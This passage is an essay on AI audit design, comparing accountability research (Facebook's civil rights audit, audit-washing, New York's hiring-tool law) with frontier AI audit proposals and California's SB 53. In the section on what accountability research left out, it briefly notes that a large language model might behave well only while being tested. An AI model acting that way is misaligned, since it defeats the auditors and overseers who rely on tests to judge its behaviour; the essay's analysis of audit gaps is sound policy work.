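*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 390 audit tools, from software to checklists, and drew on interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. Plenty of tools helped auditors evaluate systems or set standards, but only 45 helped them discover harms, including incident databases, hotlines and bug bounties. Tools for communicating results or campaigning for a remedy were also scarce, and many auditors built their own. The search was mainly in English, so it may have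 missed some tools. Still, a funder who pays for another test is adding to evaluation, the stage of an audit that already has the most tools.

### Audits as cover

An inadequate audit can also make matters worse by giving false assurance, so that a company gets credit for scrutiny without changing anything. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) calls this "audit-washing".

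Its main example is Facebook, which commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, led the work. The 89-page final report, published in July 2020, was severe. It called some of the company's decisions about President Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". Rashad Robinson, whose organisation had pushed for the audit, called it a road map without a vehicle. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said the company would adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all.

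Facebook's auditors were independent enough to criticise their client in public, but nobody had the power to make Facebook act.

The other example concerns the standard an auditor applies. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get an outside assessment, and the assessor measures the company against its own goals. Google once submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period when courts had ruled against it over privacy. An audit of a frontier developer has the same weakness if it measures the developer only against the safety framework that the developer wrote.

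### Five lessons and three later designs

By the end of 2024, then, a designer of audits for frontier AI could have found at least five lessons in this literature:

1. Somebody must have the power, or a strong motive, to act on the findings.
2. People affected by a system should help decide what auditors look for.
3. A company should not be able to decide for itself whether the duty applies.
4. Auditors need a standard that the company did not write.
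5. The results should name the company and stay where the public can find them.

The table compares these with three arrangements from AI safety. "General credit" means that Brundage and colleagues cite *Outsider Oversight*, which makes the same point, as earlier work but do not connect it to this recommendation.

| Lesson | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | California's SB 53 |
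|---|---|---|---|
| Power to act | Present, with general credit: insurers and government buyers could insist on audits | Partly present: a board committee receives the full findings | Absent: the final law requires no outside audit |
| Affected people | Not among its eight design principles | Absent: Transluce and OpenAI settle the scope | Slight: the public must have a way to contact developers |
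| Duty the company can't define away | Partly present: capability decides which developers are covered, but audits are voluntary for now | Absent: OpenAI chose to take part and can refuse requests for access | Partly present: computing power and revenue decide, but the definition of an incident is narrow |
| Outside standard | Present, with general credit: regulations and industry practice as well as the company's claims | Partly present: a standard covers the assessment, not OpenAI's conduct | Mostly absent: large developers write their own frameworks |
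| Public, lasting results | Present, with general credit: standard reports, perhaps with a public tracker | Partly present: results about released models only | Partly present: developers publish summaries, but incident reports stay confidential |

Citing earlier work is a fair test only for the first column, because laws don't include citations and announcements rarely do. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not cite Birhane and colleagues, whose paper was the most direct attempt to explain when audits lead to action.

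On the first lesson, Brundage and colleagues rely mainly on markets. They expect insurers to want audits before they cover a developer, and they recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy. This is a serious answer to the problem Facebook's auditors could not overcome, because losing insurance or a defence contract hurts a company whether or not it agrees with the report. But as New York illustrates, a company that can choose whether to publish an audit will publish when the result is good, so customers will see mostly clean audits. The proposed rules against shopping for a lenient auditor would help, but only if customers also treat a missing audit as a bad sign.

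Their definition of a frontier developer covers companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best, as measured by benchmarks. They prefer this to a threshold of computing power because capability is more closely related to risk. The definition avoids part of New York's mistake, because a company can't escape it by redescribing how its staff use the software, as an employer in New York can. A company could still dispute the choice of benchmarks, or hold back a model so that nobody outside can measure it.

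The second lesson has been adopted least, which is partly excusable. If the danger is a catastrophe, everyone is affected, and it's hard to know whom to invite. But Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm. Users, parents and doctors know things about these harms that inspecting a company's records wouldn't reveal. The accountability researchers' advice would apply here almost unchanged.

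### What accountability research left out

Accountability researchers had blind spots too, but they did address testing before release, although safety researchers sometimes talk as if they hadn't. Raji and her colleagues at Google designed their 2020 framework for use before launch, and Birhane and colleagues explicitly allow for early audits, citing one of Google's celebrity recognition software.

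The gap concerns models that a company uses but never releases. Birhane and colleagues want an audit's target to be connected, if possible, to a system in real use, and the methods they admire start from a complaint, a tip or a reporter's contact with the people harmed. A model that only writes code inside its developer's offices has no rejected applicants or angry customers to come forward. If it is doing something dangerous, the first outsider to notice may be a victim, as Hugging Face was. Brundage and colleagues say developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, which is a reason to expect more such cases.

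Another gap is deception by the system. Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: discovering harms, choosing a standard, analysing performance, and communicating the results. None of these stages includes a check on whether the system behaved differently because it was being tested. A face classifier would not have needed this check. But Birhane and colleagues include large language models among the systems people audit, and Shevlane and co-authors had warned in 2023 that such a model might behave well only during a test. This is perhaps the clearest case in which an accountability paper would have benefited from an existing safety paper.

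The last omission is assurance that rival states could rely on. Brundage and colleagues also cite international stability as a reason to audit frontier developers. If two governments agreed to limit some dangerous kind of AI, each would want evidence that held up even if the other government and its companies were lying. The highest AI Assurance Level is meant to provide roughly that kind of evidence.

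Accountability researchers had described a scale with a similar name. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives each organisation it audits one of four assurance ratings, from high to very limited. But these ratings describe how well the organisation complies with the law, whereas the AI Assurance Levels describe how much the auditors could have missed. The regulator also has less need for a scale like the AI Assurance Levels, because it can fine companies that break the rules, as it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Two rival governments have no such authority above them.

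Timing excuses some of these gaps. Almost no safety research on audits existed before 2022, when *Actionable Auditing* and the 2020 framework were written. Timing is a weaker excuse for papers published in 2024.

### Choice of scope

Authors on either side could reply that they left things out on purpose, because nobody can cover every harm in one paper and a specialist in hiring software has no duty to discuss arms control. One way to test this reply is to check whether they say what they left out and why.

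Brundage and colleagues pass this test on several points. They exclude companies that only use other people's models because, they say, developers control the models' basic capabilities and behaviour. They add that audits of developers need to be one layer among several, with separate checks on how people use the models in risky settings. They also exclude models with public weights, which raise different problems of access. Birhane and colleagues also explain that they left out studies of abstract fairness and of hypothetical models because those don't hold anybody to account.

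Dividing the work between checks on developers and checks on users is limited by the weaker of the two, though, and the audits in New York show how weak the checks on users can be. Employers usually lease their hiring tools from a vendor. According to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor the auditor it hires typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of the model. Brundage and colleagues describe a related difficulty: an audit of a company that builds on somebody else's model would be fully credible only if the underlying model had been audited too. A scheme in which the developer's auditor passed relevant findings on to the employer's auditor would draw on both points, so a designer who read only one literature would be less likely to think of it.

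### Would a citation have changed anything?

It is often easy to find a design flaw and an earlier warning about it, but almost always hard to show that the designers would have heeded the warning.

Accountability researchers, civil rights groups and auditors all commented on the draft rules for Local Law 144, but the law still let employers decide whether it applied to them. Gerchick and colleagues cite a study of those comments which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of the tools covered. California's legislators likewise removed the audit requirement from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. Better citation of accountability research would not have prevented either outcome, because the people who weakened these laws did so knowingly.

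Research proposals are a more promising place to look for influence, since researchers can recommend what they like, but even a proposal can cite a paper without being influenced by it. Brundage and colleagues cite *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which calls for reports of harm from the people affected, yet none of their principles is specifically about those people. They may have considered the idea and judged it unsuitable, or they may have read the paper only for its advice on conflicts of interest, and the citation doesn't show which.

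The most plausible harms from overlooking earlier work are therefore modest. The voluntary assessments at OpenAI began without a public commitment to act on the findings, six years after Facebook's audit showed how little a critical report achieves by itself. The assessors may have known this and taken the best terms they could get, but a well-known precedent might have helped them argue for better ones.

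### Lost knowledge and lost credit

When researchers don't cite earlier work, knowledge, credit or both can be lost, and different people bear the loss. A designer who repeats an old mistake mainly harms people outside research, such as an applicant whom a biased tool rejects or a company that somebody else's agents attack. Later auditors also lose time. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for documents that a central register would have put in one place. If a public scheme for frontier audits has no register, the next team will have to do the same.

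Earlier researchers lose out when their ideas are reused without credit. This probably matters most to people without a secure post and least to those already famous in both fields, but there are no good figures. Measuring the effect would require comparing the careers of researchers who were credited when their ideas were reused with the careers of those who weren't, then separating the effect of the missing credit from other influences on their careers.

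Credit for earlier work and the lessons from it can be lost separately. When a later writer uses model cards properly but doesn't name their inventors, only the credit is lost. The general footnote in *Frontier AI Auditing* shows the opposite risk, since a note can credit earlier authors without passing on what they learned about why so many audits changed nothing.
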